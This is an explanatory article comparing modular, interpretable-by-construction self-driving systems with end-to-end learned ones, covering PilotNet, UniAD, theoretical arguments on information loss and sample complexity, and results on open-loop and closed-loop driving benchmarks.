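# Will interpretable-by-construction AI architectures stay competitive with end-to-end systems?

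## What do "modular", "end-to-end" and "interpretable by construction" mean?

Some AI systems reach their outputs through intermediate steps that people can read and check. In others, one large network turns raw input into final output through intermediate numbers that have no obvious meaning. Many people who work on AI safety would prefer the readable kind, because a person could inspect how a system reached a decision before relying on it. Whether developers will build such systems depends a good deal on how much performance they would lose.

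Self-driving cars provide the longest engineering record on that question. Their software turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into steering, throttle and braking. A *modular pipeline* splits this job into parts that pass human-readable outputs to each other. Engineers train an *end-to-end system* as a whole to turn raw input into a driving decision, without requiring a human-readable step in between. A *modular end-to-end system* has recognisable parts and some readable outputs, but engineers train the parts together, and learned features connect them.

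### One pedestrian, three designs

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 14 metres ahead.

A modular pipeline does its job in a fixed sequence of stages, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) lists as sensing, localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception might output a box labelled "pedestrian", two metres to the right of the car's path and moving left at 1.4 metres per second. Prediction extends that motion and puts the pedestrian in front of the car in about 1.4 seconds, just as the car arrives. Planning picks a path that brakes within the lane, and control converts the path into brake pressure. An engineer can look up each hand-off, or *interface*, in the log. If the car failed to brake, they can check whether the box was missing, the forecast was wrong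 or the plan didn't account for the forecast. But each stage receives only what the interface carries. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) points out that a detector typically outputs a box and a class label and drops the rest of the scene. If the pedestrian was looking at a phone, the planner can't use that information.

The best-known single network is PilotNet, which the chip company NVIDIA described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) and named later. It takes the image from one front camera and outputs one number, the inverse of the turning radius. PilotNet only steers, so to apply it to the pedestrian example, imagine the same design with a second output for the brake. An engineer could read the image and the two output numbers. The nine layers between them have about 250,000 adjustable weights, and the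 NVIDIA team noted that there is no clean break between the layers that extract features and the layers that steer. If this car failed to brake, nobody could tell from the weights alone whether the network had missed the pedestrian or had detected the pedestrian and still not braked.

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents UniAD (Unified Autonomous Driving), which has the parts of a pipeline but connects them differently. It merges several camera views into a bird's-eye grid of 200 by 200 cells, each about half a metre wide and holding 256 learned numbers. A tracking module searches the grid for road users and represents each one as a *query*, another list of 256 numbers. Software can decode the query into a box on a screen, so the pedestrian would show up much as in the pipeline. But the next module receives the query and the pedestrian's position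 rather than the box. Other modules map the lanes and crossings, forecast six possible paths for each road user over the next six seconds, and predict which ground will be occupied over the next two. The planner outputs six waypoints covering three seconds, and a final hand-written step moves them away from ground predicted to be occupied.

An engineer could therefore read a box, several forecast paths, an occupancy map and a plan. Hu and colleagues show these outputs in their supplement for a car yielding to two pedestrians crossing the street. It is harder to say how far to trust the pedestrian forecasts, because the reported forecasting scores cover only vehicles.

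### From ALVINN to the large driving models

End-to-end driving dates back to at least 1989, earlier than many accounts suggest. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a Carnegie Mellon University network with a single hidden layer of 29 units that turned camera and laser readings into a steering direction. It drove a converted van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. A conventional image-processing system from the same university drove the course about as accurately at twice the speed, but the university's vision groups had needed many months of development and tuning to reach that level of performance, while ALVINN's training took half an hour.

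For the next two decades the pipelines did better. The US defence research agency DARPA held races for driverless vehicles in 2004, 2005 and 2007, the last in a mock city with traffic, parking and intersections. Six vehicles finished the 2007 race, according to DARPA, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won in just over four hours. The team's paper, *Autonomous driving in urban environments* (2008), describes three layers of planning: one chose the streets, one handled lane changes and precedence at intersections, and one steered around obstacles. DARPA also funded a small end-to-end project in those years. Its vehicle, a radio-controlled model called DAVE, averaged about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings.

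PilotNet, DAVE's successor, learned from about 72 hours of human driving. It steered a full-size car for roughly 98% of a typical trip in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns. Bojarski and colleagues also argued that engineers choose intermediate goals such as lane detection because humans can interpret them, and that nothing guarantees those goals give the best driving. People have repeated this argument against readable steps ever since.

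UniAD was a partial answer to this that kept the parts but trained them to improve the final plan. Since 2024 the largest companies have moved towards *large driving models*, which learn from the recorded driving of whole fleets much as language models learn from text. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the shift to version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, in which one network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. NVIDIA and Rivian have since published plans of their own. Developers commonly train such a model first to imitate good human drivers, then use reinforcement learning (rewarding safe, smooth outcomes, often in simulation) to teach it to handle rare and dangerous situations.

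### Learned parts and readable interfaces are separate matters

As the systems changed, the term "end-to-end" came to cover more kinds of them. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) applied it to any system in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions, whatever the inputs, outputs or number of training stages. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) reserved it for a single model that handles everything from perception to control. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Guan, Liu and colleagues call the term overloaded and note that many influential recent systems keep plenty of internal structure. They consider these systems end-to-end because training couples that structure to the final driving behaviour. The 2020 definition puts PilotNet and UniAD in the same category, but UniAD needs a separate name because the two differ greatly in what a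 person can inspect.

Much of the confusion about these terms comes from conflating two properties: whether people write a part or training produces it, and whether people can read what passes between the parts. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) shows how freely these properties combine. Look froze UniAD's learned perception and replaced its learned planner with sixteen hand-written ones based on textbook methods. These planners take UniAD's tracked objects and their forecasts, the predicted occupancy and the drivable area as input, and output six waypoints, as the learned planner did.

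| System | How the parts came about | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Boss (2007) | Mostly hand-written | Tracked vehicles, obstacles, position on a road model |
| UniAD's perception with Look's planners (2026) | Learned perception, hand-written planning | Objects with forecasts, occupancy, drivable area |
| A learned detector feeding a learned planner | Learned | A list of objects |
| UniAD (2023) | Learned, with a hand-written final adjustment | Mostly learned features, plus an occupancy map at the last step |
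| PilotNet (2016) | Learned | Nothing a person can read |

The middle row matters most for the question of how much transparency reduces performance. Such a system learns its rules, but an engineer can still read its interface. Guan and colleagues list a research example, PlanT, a learned planner that works from objects instead of raw images. (The reverse combination, hand-written parts with unreadable interfaces, hardly occurs, because a programmer has to know what an input means to write a rule about it.) A system becomes opaque when training determines what its parts pass to each other, not merely because the parts are learned. If transparency reduces performance, it has to do so mainly by preventing training from determining this.

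### Construction, explanation and what drives the decision

A system is *interpretable by construction* if its readable parts help produce the output. Explanation after training leaves the system unchanged and adds a separate analysis. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers...*, added such an analysis to PilotNet, a network that steers a car from camera images. They averaged the activity in each layer that processes the image, enlarged the map from the top layer to the size of the one below, multiplied the two, and repeated this down to the camera image. The result highlights the regions that most influence steering, such as lane markings, the bases of other cars, and grass at the edge of the road.

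They then checked the highlights by experiment. Shifting only the highlighted regions sideways changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the method finds the regions that affect steering, but it doesn't show what the network represents there. A highlight around the pedestrian would show that those pixels mattered, but not that the network had represented a person, or a person about to cross. The car would also drive the same with the highlighting switched off.

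Some of UniAD's readable outputs feed directly into its plan, and others don't. The occupancy map does, because the final step moves the waypoints away from occupied ground. In the team's own test, this lowered the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%. The boxes on the screen are less directly connected to the plan. The planner never receives them and works instead from the bird's-eye grid and a query that represents the self-driving car. Hu and colleagues show a scene in which the tracker missed a stationary car in two consecutive frames and a fast-approaching one in the first. The planner's attention, the weights that set how much each part of the grid contributes, was still high at both cars. They count this as robustness, and for driving it probably is, but it makes the plan harder to inspect because the plan may depend on something missing from the readable list. This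 evidence is only suggestive, since a high attention weight doesn't prove that the car changed the plan.

Look found the opposite mismatch. In one simulated scene, UniAD's perception detects a stationary car 20 metres ahead, but its learned planner drives into the car after four seconds. The best hand-written planner, using the same perception, passes the car on the left. So a readable output can be correct and still not determine what the self-driving car does.

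A simple way to tell the cases apart is to edit the readable part and see whether the decision changes. If the pedestrian's box is erased in a strict pipeline, the car drives on as if the road were clear. In UniAD, the grid would still contain information about the pedestrian, so the car might brake anyway. Language-model researchers aim for the strict version with a *concept bottleneck*, a layer that forces the output to pass through named, human-understandable concepts.

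### Measuring "competitive"

A transparent system's *capability cost* is the capability it gives up compared with an opaque system built with the same resources. The most direct measure is the *score gap*, the difference in test results when both systems have the same data, computation and engineering effort. Score gaps are easy to report but can mislead, because two points near the top of a benchmark may be much harder to gain than two points in the middle.

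The *compute multiplier* avoids some of that by fixing the score. If the transparent system needs training computation *C*ₜ to reach a given score and the opaque one needs *C*ₒ, the multiplier is *m* = *C*ₜ / *C*ₒ. A buyer or a competitor may care more about *delay*, the number of months between the date an opaque system first reaches a score and the date a transparent one does. Under the simple assumptions that both kinds of developer have the same budget and that the computation it buys doubles every *d* months, the delay is about *d* × log₂ *m*. For example, if computation doubles every six months, a multiplier of 4 means a delay of a year. The formula fails if the readable interface discards something the task requires, because no amount of computation will then reach the score.

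"The same resources" has to include the computation used while the car is driving. UniAD processes 4.2 camera frames per second when it runs only detection, and 1.8 when it runs all its tasks.

The type of test matters as much as the measure. An *open-loop* test compares a planned path with a recording of a human drive, and the plan doesn't affect what happens next. Suppose the recorded driver braked for the pedestrian and the planner would brake half a second later. The measured error is a few metres at most, and the next frame puts the car back where the human had it. In a *closed-loop* test, usually run in simulation, the car brakes late and is then closer to the pedestrian with less time left. Guan and colleagues conclude that open-loop distance errors alone are limited evidence of safe driving, partly because they often don't show whether a system can recover from its own mistakes.

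NVIDIA's 2016 simulator was an early closed-loop test. It warped recorded video to match where the network's steering would have taken the car, and it counted an intervention whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane. Each intervention counted as six seconds of non-autonomous driving, so ten of them in ten minutes gave a score of 90% autonomy. The other cars in the video could not react to the network's driving, as they can in some newer simulators. Some closed-loop tests give the planner, then called a *privileged planner*, the true positions of all objects and a detailed map. Its success is weak evidence of how well a system would drive from cameras, and Look notes that earlier wins for rule-based planners over learned ones came under these conditions.

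### Driving as evidence about other AI

Driving is informative about AI in general because the same trade-off appears there and is measurable. Engineers can hold the perception fixed and swap the planner, as Look did, and crashes are an objective measure of failure. Companies have also had to risk their own money on which design to sell.

Driving is a narrow task, though. UniAD's final output is six points on the ground, however complicated the street, while a general AI system may have to draft a contract or plan an experiment. People also had words for lanes, cars and pedestrians long before anyone automated driving, and UniAD's road map needs only four categories. Nobody has a comparable list for the steps of a legal argument or a research plan, so making a general system's parts readable may well reduce its performance more than it would a driving system's.

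Response time, however, constrains driving systems more than language models. At 10 metres per second, a car travels a third of a metre between frames at PilotNet's 30 frames per second, and 5.6 metres at the 1.8 frames per second that Hu and colleagues measured for UniAD on a data-centre processor. Hard braking from 10 metres per second takes about 7 metres, so with the pedestrian 14 metres away, UniAD can start braking one frame late but not two. A language model can often take minutes to produce extra readable steps, which costs money but doesn't endanger a pedestrian.

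## Why might readable interfaces cost performance, and when might they help?

A readable interface fixes in advance what information about the road reaches a driving system's planner. This restriction can never improve the best possible planner and will often make it worse, which is the main reason to expect readable interfaces to reduce performance. But no real planner is the best possible one, and when data is limited, splitting the task into readable steps can make it much easier to learn and test. The net effect depends on whether the lost information hurts more than the readable steps help.

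### What a summary leaves out

Call the sensor data *X* and the summary that crosses the interface *Z* = *f*(*X*). *Z* might be a list of boxes. Let *L*(*a*, *Y*) be the cost of taking action *a* when *Y* is what happens next on the road. Then

min E[*L*(π(*X*), *Y*)] ≤ min E[*L*(ρ(*Z*), *Y*)]

The left side is the average cost of the best planner π given the full input *X*, and the right side is the average cost of the best planner ρ given only the summary *Z*. The left side is never larger, because a planner with access to *X* can compute *Z* and copy ρ. The two sides are equal only if *Z* keeps everything relevant to the decision, so that scenes with the same summary never need different actions. For example, omitting the colour of the sky from *Z* doesn't raise the average cost.

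A planner can perform much worse if its interface leaves out where pedestrians are looking. Suppose 100 pedestrians stand at the kerb, and the interface represents them with identical boxes. Ten are looking at their phones, and five of those ten step out. The other ninety are watching the road and stay put. Slowing down carries a penalty of 1 and always prevents a crash, while driving on when someone steps out carries a penalty of 100. A planner that receives only the boxes has to treat everyone as a 5% risk, so it slows for all 100 pedestrians, for a total penalty of 100. A planner that also receives gaze slows only for the ten on their phones, for a total of 10. In this case, the missing information makes the car slow down too often. If the penalty for slowing were 6 instead, perhaps because of close traffic behind, the box-only planner would do better on average by driving on, and it would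 hit five people.

Waymo researchers measured a loss of this kind in forecasting. *MoST* (Mu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) added learned features from cameras and laser scanners to a forecaster whose inputs were boxes, a road map and traffic lights. One version cut the average error of the best forecast by 10.3%. Another raised the team's main accuracy score by 6.6%, and by 12.4% on a set of especially hard scenes.

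The team gives pedestrian pose and gaze as examples of what boxes omit, but most of the gain came from sensor features for objects outside the detector's categories, which had no box. Removing those features lowered the score from 0.432 to 0.411, the same as with no sensor features. Removing the features for detected road users lowered it only to 0.427. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* gives the example of a ball on the road, which a modular planner can't respond to until engineers make "ball" a detectable object. Engineers can fix some of this without giving up readability, for instance by adding a box for "unidentified object".

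Opaque systems also summarise their input. According to *MOJITO* (2026), most end-to-end designs compress the camera images into a feature map before planning. Unlike with a readable interface, training determines what is kept. Even then, a system may keep information without using it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes driving models whose internal features reveal a hazard that the models fail to act on.

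### Errors that pass down the line

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists compounding errors among the weaknesses of modular systems. Suppose a pipeline has five stages, each correct 99% of the time. If the stages fail independently and any failure ruins the result, the pipeline is correct 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% of the time.

Real stages don't fail independently. Heavy rain may cause the detector and the tracker to fail in the same scene, and overlapping failures spoil fewer scenes overall. With five stages at 99%, the pipeline's success rate must lie between 95% (no overlap) and 99% (complete overlap), so independence is close to the worst case. These limits hold only if each stage achieves 99% inside the pipeline. Engineers often measure a stage on clean inputs, and it does worse on the flawed output of the previous stage.

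Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, found large losses of this kind in three pedestrian forecasters. They trained each one on clean histories and tested it on real tracker output. They then retrained it on histories with realistic tracking noise, guided by a teacher model that had seen the clean versions. On footage from a street camera in Oxford, retraining cut one forecaster's average error from 0.81 to 0.51 metres and another's from 1.57 to 0.56.

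Errors also persist over time. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames and each miss is independent, the chance that it misses the pedestrian in five given frames in a row is 1 in 10 billion. If each miss is followed by another 90% of the time, the chance is about 1 in 150. Da Silva Martins and colleagues found that all three forecasters did better when trained with noise that drifts from frame to frame than with independent noise.

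Part of the performance loss is avoidable. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* that most forecasters take only the most likely values from perception, which makes them overconfident. The remedy is to pass on the uncertainty as well. Suppose two detections two metres apart are equally likely to be the pedestrian, and each position has a standard deviation of half a metre. The total variance is the average variance within the candidates (0.25) plus the variance between them (1), which gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 metres. A forecaster given that number can allow for both possibilities. Da Silva Martins and colleagues report that including this kind of uncertainty in the inputs improved all three of their forecasters.

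The results for road maps are more mixed. *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (2024) reports that the models HiVT and DenseTNT made better forecasts when they were given the uncertainty of a map built while driving. But *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) found that earlier methods of this type generally made DenseTNT worse, and that a method that also took the vehicle's motion into account did better. A standard deviation is as readable as a position, so passing on uncertainty doesn't make the interface less transparent.

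### Training perception for the plan

Engineers usually tune a detector for detection accuracy. A missed parked car on a side street may then count as much as a missed pedestrian 14 metres ahead, and the detector spends effort on objects that can't affect the plan. Joint training addresses this by minimising a combined loss such as

*L* = *L*(plan) + λ *L*(detection)

The training algorithm computes how a small change to each perception weight would affect the plan and adjusts the weight accordingly. λ sets how much detection accuracy counts in the loss, separately from its effect on the plan. At λ = 0, nothing in the loss keeps the boxes accurate or even recognisable as boxes.

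*GenieDrive* (2025) reports direct evidence of this trade-off in a driving simulator. One network compresses a 3D map of occupied space, and another forecasts how the compressed map will change. Training the two together improved the forecasts but made the compressed map worse at reproducing the original scene. The forecasts peaked after 16 passes through the data and then deteriorated. Joint training also worsened the forecasts of two rival systems, so it doesn't reliably improve them.

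*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023), an operations research paper, compares two ways of making decisions from data. One estimates a model of the world and then chooses the best action under it, while the other fits the model directly to the quality of the decisions. The paper proves that fitting to decisions works better when the assumed form of the model is wrong, but separate estimation works better when the form is right and data are plentiful. For driving, this suggests that joint training helps most where boxes and lanes describe the road badly.

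Engineers can also keep the interface while focusing perception on what matters to the plan. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) scores a detector by how much its errors change the planner's output. People without special training agreed with this score more often than with standard detection scores. But *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that such scores depend on the planner, so a new planner requires new scores.

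*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea while the car is driving. The system runs a low-resolution detector, then inserts imaginary objects at various places to see where one would change the planner's action. It re-examines at high resolution only those places and the detections on which the current action depends. On three datasets, it chose the same action as full high-resolution processing in 97.5–98.7% of frames, using 22–27% of the pixels. The main planner was a simple braking controller, and the full-resolution action isn't always correct. Readability made this system more efficient, because the method works only if the planner accepts a list of objects to which software can add an imaginary one.

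### The case for readable steps

The best-known theoretical defence of modular systems is *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) of Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance technology. They asked how many examples it takes to establish that a system fails with probability at most ε. A system that fails at twice that rate produces one failure per 1/(2ε) examples on average. With far fewer examples, a tester will probably see no failures and can't distinguish it from a system that fails at rate ε. Validating an end-to-end system therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, and they expected training to take several orders of magnitude more.

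Readable parts allow a shortcut if an accident requires several of them to fail at once. Let *z*₁, …, *z*ₜ be those failures. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume *approximate independence*: earlier failures raise the probability of the next one by at most a factor *c*. The probability that all *t* happen together is then at most

*c*ᵗ × P(*z*₁) × … × P(*z*ₜ)

With three failures of about one in a million each and *c* = 1.1, this comes to roughly 10⁻¹⁸, a rate too low for anyone to verify by driving. They conclude that end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples in some cases. The probabilities multiply as in the 99% pipeline, but here the parts back each other up. Five parts that each work 99% of the time fail about 5% of the time in sequence, but if they fail independently and any one of them is enough, all five fail together only once in 10 billion.

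The size of the advantage depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose engineers test a camera detector and a radar detector on the same million scenes and neither misses a vehicle. At 95% confidence, the paper's formula puts each miss rate below about 15 in a million. With *c* = 1.1, the probability that both miss the same vehicle is below about 2.6 in 10 billion. For an end-to-end system with a million failure-free scenes, the bound is 12 in a million, about 45,000 times higher. But if some vehicles are hard for both sensors, so that the radar misses one in ten of those the camera misses, the joint bound is 1.5 in a million, only eight times lower than the end-to-end bound. The test can't rule this out, because neither detector failed in any of the million scenes.

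Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend a similar assumption about position by arguing that vehicles in dangerous positions are close and therefore easier to detect. That is reasonable for a car directly ahead, but a pedestrian behind a parked van is dangerous because the van hides them.

Their bound for the whole system also includes a remainder, the probability that the system fails even though every part works properly. They assume it is close to zero and give a tyre explosion as an example of such a failure. The case of the pedestrian looking at a phone is another, since the car may hit someone even when the detector, tracker and planner all do their jobs correctly. If the information-loss argument is right, this remainder isn't small.

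*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) compared training a network with and without intermediate labels. Each small image contained a line that sloped up (+1) or down (−1), and the network had to output the product of the labels of *k* images. The end-to-end version learned only from the product, while the decomposed version used the same architecture but also learned from each image's label. The end-to-end network succeeded with one or two images but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 training steps. The decomposed network found a good solution within 2,500 steps.

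The reason is that partial progress hardly improves accuracy on the final answer. A network that judges each slope correctly 60% of the time gets the product of three right only (1 + 0.2³)/2 = 50.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. With labels for each image, the training signal reflects the full improvement from 50% to 60%. The paper proves, for an idealised version of the task, that the useful training signal shrinks exponentially with *k*.

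Products are an extreme case because one wrong slope always flips the answer. In driving, somewhat better pedestrian detection usually gives somewhat better braking, so the training signal should be much stronger. The experiment shows that end-to-end training can fail on a task with easy parts, but not that driving is such a task.

### What has changed since 2017

Newer theory suggests that hiding the intermediate steps increases the computation needed for learning more than the data needed. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) study systems that apply one unknown rule *T* times and output the last result. A learner sees either every step or only the final answer. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) prove that with visible steps, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on *T*.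 With only final answers, it grows at most in proportion to *T*, and almost any slower rate is possible, including no growth.

That is far from an exponential gap, but it ignores computing time. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves a related bound with a method that tries every combination of hidden steps. For 100 examples with ten yes-or-no steps each, that is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) notes that learning from final answers alone can be intractable even for simple repeated rules. These results fit language models better than driving pipelines, where each stage has its own rule. In that case, learners may need examples in proportion to *T* even when they see every step, according to Joshi and colleagues.

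Pretraining makes the 2017 result less relevant in practice. The line-slope network started with random weights, but a modern driving model often starts with an image network trained on huge collections of pictures, which may already separate pedestrians from lampposts. Much of the difficult early learning is then complete before training on driving examples begins.

Intermediate labels still help a little. Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, used an image-labelling model and an object detector as teachers for end-to-end systems that started with pretrained image networks. The image labels improved all six systems by 0.3 to 1.0 points on a simulated driving benchmark. Object detection raised the strongest system's score from 46.3 to 47.7. The researchers then discarded both teachers, and the finished system drives without producing boxes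 or labels.

The 2017 experiment is evidence for using human-understandable labels during training, and UniAD benefits from them in the same way. But the experiment gives developers no reason to keep a readable interface in the finished car.

Simulation can help end-to-end systems avoid the 1/ε problem too. If pedestrians step out from behind vans once per 100,000 kilometres, and simulated tests show that the system hits at most one in 10,000 of them, multiplying the two rates gives at most one such crash per billion kilometres. This calculation breaks the risk down by situation rather than by component. It requires a realistic simulator and a complete list of dangerous situations, and showing that both requirements are met may be as hard as showing approximate independence.

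Reinforcement learning from scratch would face the weak-signal problem again, since the system has to learn from a single crash which of many earlier decisions was wrong. Imitating human drivers first reduces that difficulty.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

Many people expect end-to-end systems to win because of *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into systems, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. Breakthroughs come instead from search and learning, general methods that use more computation. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He also warns against building in simple ideas about space, objects and multiple agents, which are close to what a driving interface contains.

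The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that successful systems still rely on human knowledge, which has moved into the design of networks and the labelling of data. Image networks, for example, are structured to recognise an object anywhere in the picture. Brooks also wants to count the total cost, including electricity, and says a self-driving car's computers need 2,500 watts. A reader commenting on the post suggests, as a compromise, building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions but not right ones.

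Brooks is right that human knowledge moved into the training, since people chose the categories, such as "road" and "pedestrian", that Zhang and colleagues' teacher models had learned. His prediction that slower progress in chips would make large-scale learning impractical has held up less well, as large driving models have become widespread.

Sutton's history is good evidence against hand-written rules and features, but weaker evidence against readable interfaces, because a learned detector can pass objects to a learned planner and both can improve with more computation. The lesson applies to the interface only if the information people chose to pass through it eventually limits performance. Sutton also considers only performance, so he leaves open whether a readable system might be worth some loss of it.

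### What each side predicts

The two positions lead to different expectations about the same experiments.

| Test | If the interface is the main limit | If learning and validation are the main limits |
|---|---|---|
| More data and computation | Modular systems level off while end-to-end systems keep improving | Both improve, and modular systems need fewer examples for the same score |
| Planner receives true object positions | It still fails where the answer depends on omitted details | It drives as well as an end-to-end system or better |
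| Engineers add gaze, uncertainty or unidentified objects to the interface | Gains are small because other omissions remain | Most of any gap closes |
| Developers remove intermediate labels from training | Little changes once the training data are large enough | Performance drops, most of all when data are scarce |
| Rare and dangerous scenes | Modular systems fail on things their designers didn't list | End-to-end systems fail on things they have seldom seen |

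If a planner does well with true positions but badly with camera-based detections, the problem is perception, and making the interface opaque may not help. Removing the labels isn't enough to test whether a readable interface improves performance, because the labels may help during training even if the finished system drives just as well without readable outputs. In that case, developers would have a performance reason to collect the labels but not to keep the interface.

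## Which kind of system drives better in controlled tests?

As of late 2026, the top scores on the main public driving benchmarks belong to systems that pass learned features, not readable objects, to a learned planner. These systems also differ from the readable ones in training data and planner design, so the scores alone don't show how much readability hurts performance. Experiments that change one part and keep the rest the same are more informative. They address whether hand-written planners drive worse than learned ones, whether readable scene descriptions make a planner perform worse, and whether training the parts together helps.

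### Why open-loop scores misled researchers

For years, researchers compared end-to-end planners mostly on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city drives. These open-loop tests measured the average distance between planned and recorded positions, and how often the plan would have led to a collision. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang et al., 2024) argues that such scores can't fully reflect how well a system drives.

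*Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) notes that a planner can score well without looking at the road, by extrapolating the car's own motion. *Look* lists results for Ego-MLP, a small network that receives the car's speed and recent motion but no camera images. Its average error on nuScenes was 0.35 metres, against 0.66 for the original UniAD, and its plans collided less often (0.37% against 0.62%).

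This can happen because most recordings show cars carrying on as before. Suppose that in 98 of 100 clips the road is clear, and a blind planner that holds its speed ends up 0.3 metres from the recorded position. In the other two clips the driver brakes for a pedestrian, and the blind planner ends up 10 metres too far ahead. Its average error is 0.49 metres. A planner that brakes for both pedestrians but always drives 0.6 metres to one side of the recorded path has an average error of 0.6 metres, so it scores worse than the blind planner, which hits both pedestrians.

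Small scoring choices can also reverse a ranking. Look's most accurate textbook planner collided more often than UniAD's planner on UniAD's own collision test (0.75% against 0.28%), but less often on a stricter test (0.14% against 0.53%). Most of the extra collisions on UniAD's test came from two scenes in which the car was standing still and the test put the car's outline in the wrong place.

Recent work still finds a mismatch between open-loop error and closed-loop driving. *ContinualDrive* (2026) reports that further training on pooled data cut one planner's open-loop error from 3.56 to 2.95 metres but didn't raise its closed-loop score above its starting value.

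### How newer benchmarks score a drive

Four newer benchmarks check what a plan would lead to, but they differ in the inputs they give the planner and in how much of the drive they simulate.

| Benchmark | What the system receives | What happens after it plans |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | True object positions and a detailed map | The car drives on in simulation, and other road users replay a recording or react |
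| NAVSIM | Real camera and laser recordings | A simulator carries out one four-second plan |
| Bench2Drive | Sensor data from CARLA, a driving simulator | The car drives 220 short routes with staged hazards |
| HUGSIM | Camera images rendered from 3D reconstructions of real drives | The car drives on through 436 scenarios, most with inserted cars |

NAVSIM multiplies hard safety checks by a weighted average of softer goals. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) gives the formula for version 1:

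score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC checks that the car causes no collision, and DAC checks that it stays on drivable ground. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, and C measures comfort. A plan that passes every check but makes only 60% of the possible progress scores (3 + 5 + 2)/12, or 83%. A plan that hits the pedestrian scores zero, even if it follows the recorded path closely.

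Version 2 adds driving direction and traffic lights to the hard checks, and lane keeping and smoothness between successive plans to the average. It also does not penalize a fault if the human driver committed the same one in that scene, as *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) explains. *SV-WAM* (2026) reports 12,146 scenes in the ordinary test set, navtest, and 450 in the difficult one, navhard. On navhard, the score for each real scene is multiplied by the average score on synthetic follow-up scenes, with more weight on those closest to where the plan ends. A system that scores 90% on the real scene and averages 65% on the follow-ups therefore gets a combined score of about 59%. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) describes the rule in more detail.

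A planner that receives only the car's own motion does worse on navtest than on nuScenes, but not as badly as one might expect. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a navtest score of 64.0 for one such network and 76.7 for TransFuser, an established camera-and-laser system.

Bench2Drive's driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. Its success rate is the share of routes that a system finishes without a serious infraction, according to *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026). HUGSIM's score is route completion multiplied by the average of a safety and comfort score calculated at each step.

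Closed-loop scores also have flaws. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's separate comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still (the correlation across eight models was 0.97). HUGSIM's hardest tier includes cars that hit the tested car whatever it does. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that accelerating straight ahead without reacting to anything scores 22.7 out of 100 on that tier, higher than every system that does react.

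### Do hand-written planners drive worse than learned ones?

In 2023, a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed beat the learned planners on nuPlan. It uses a standard car-following formula to generate several candidate plans, then picks the best with a scoring function that closely resembles the benchmark's own. Like other privileged planners, it receives true object positions and a map, so its win is weak evidence about driving from cameras.

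*Look* collected scores for PDM-Closed and later planners. The scores below are from simulations in which other road users react. Val14 is a general set of scenarios, and researchers built Test14-hard from scenarios in which PDM-Closed performs poorly.

| Planner | Type | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| PLUTO | Learned, with rules | 89.7 | 76.9 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.8 | 69.2 |
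| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned, with rules | 92.9 | 82.0 |
| CaRL | Learned by reinforcement | 90.6 | – |
| Look's best textbook planner here | Rules | 90.4 | 79.3 |

(Look's abstract gives PDM-Closed 76.1 on Test14-hard instead of the 75.2 in the results table, but the textbook planner is ahead either way.) Adding rules to the learned Diffusion Planner raised its score by 10 points on one set and 13 on the other. A purely learned planner has since caught up, at least on Val14. Xiong and colleagues trained it without human driving data, using *self-play*, in which copies of the planner drive among each other in a simulator, and it scored 94.2.

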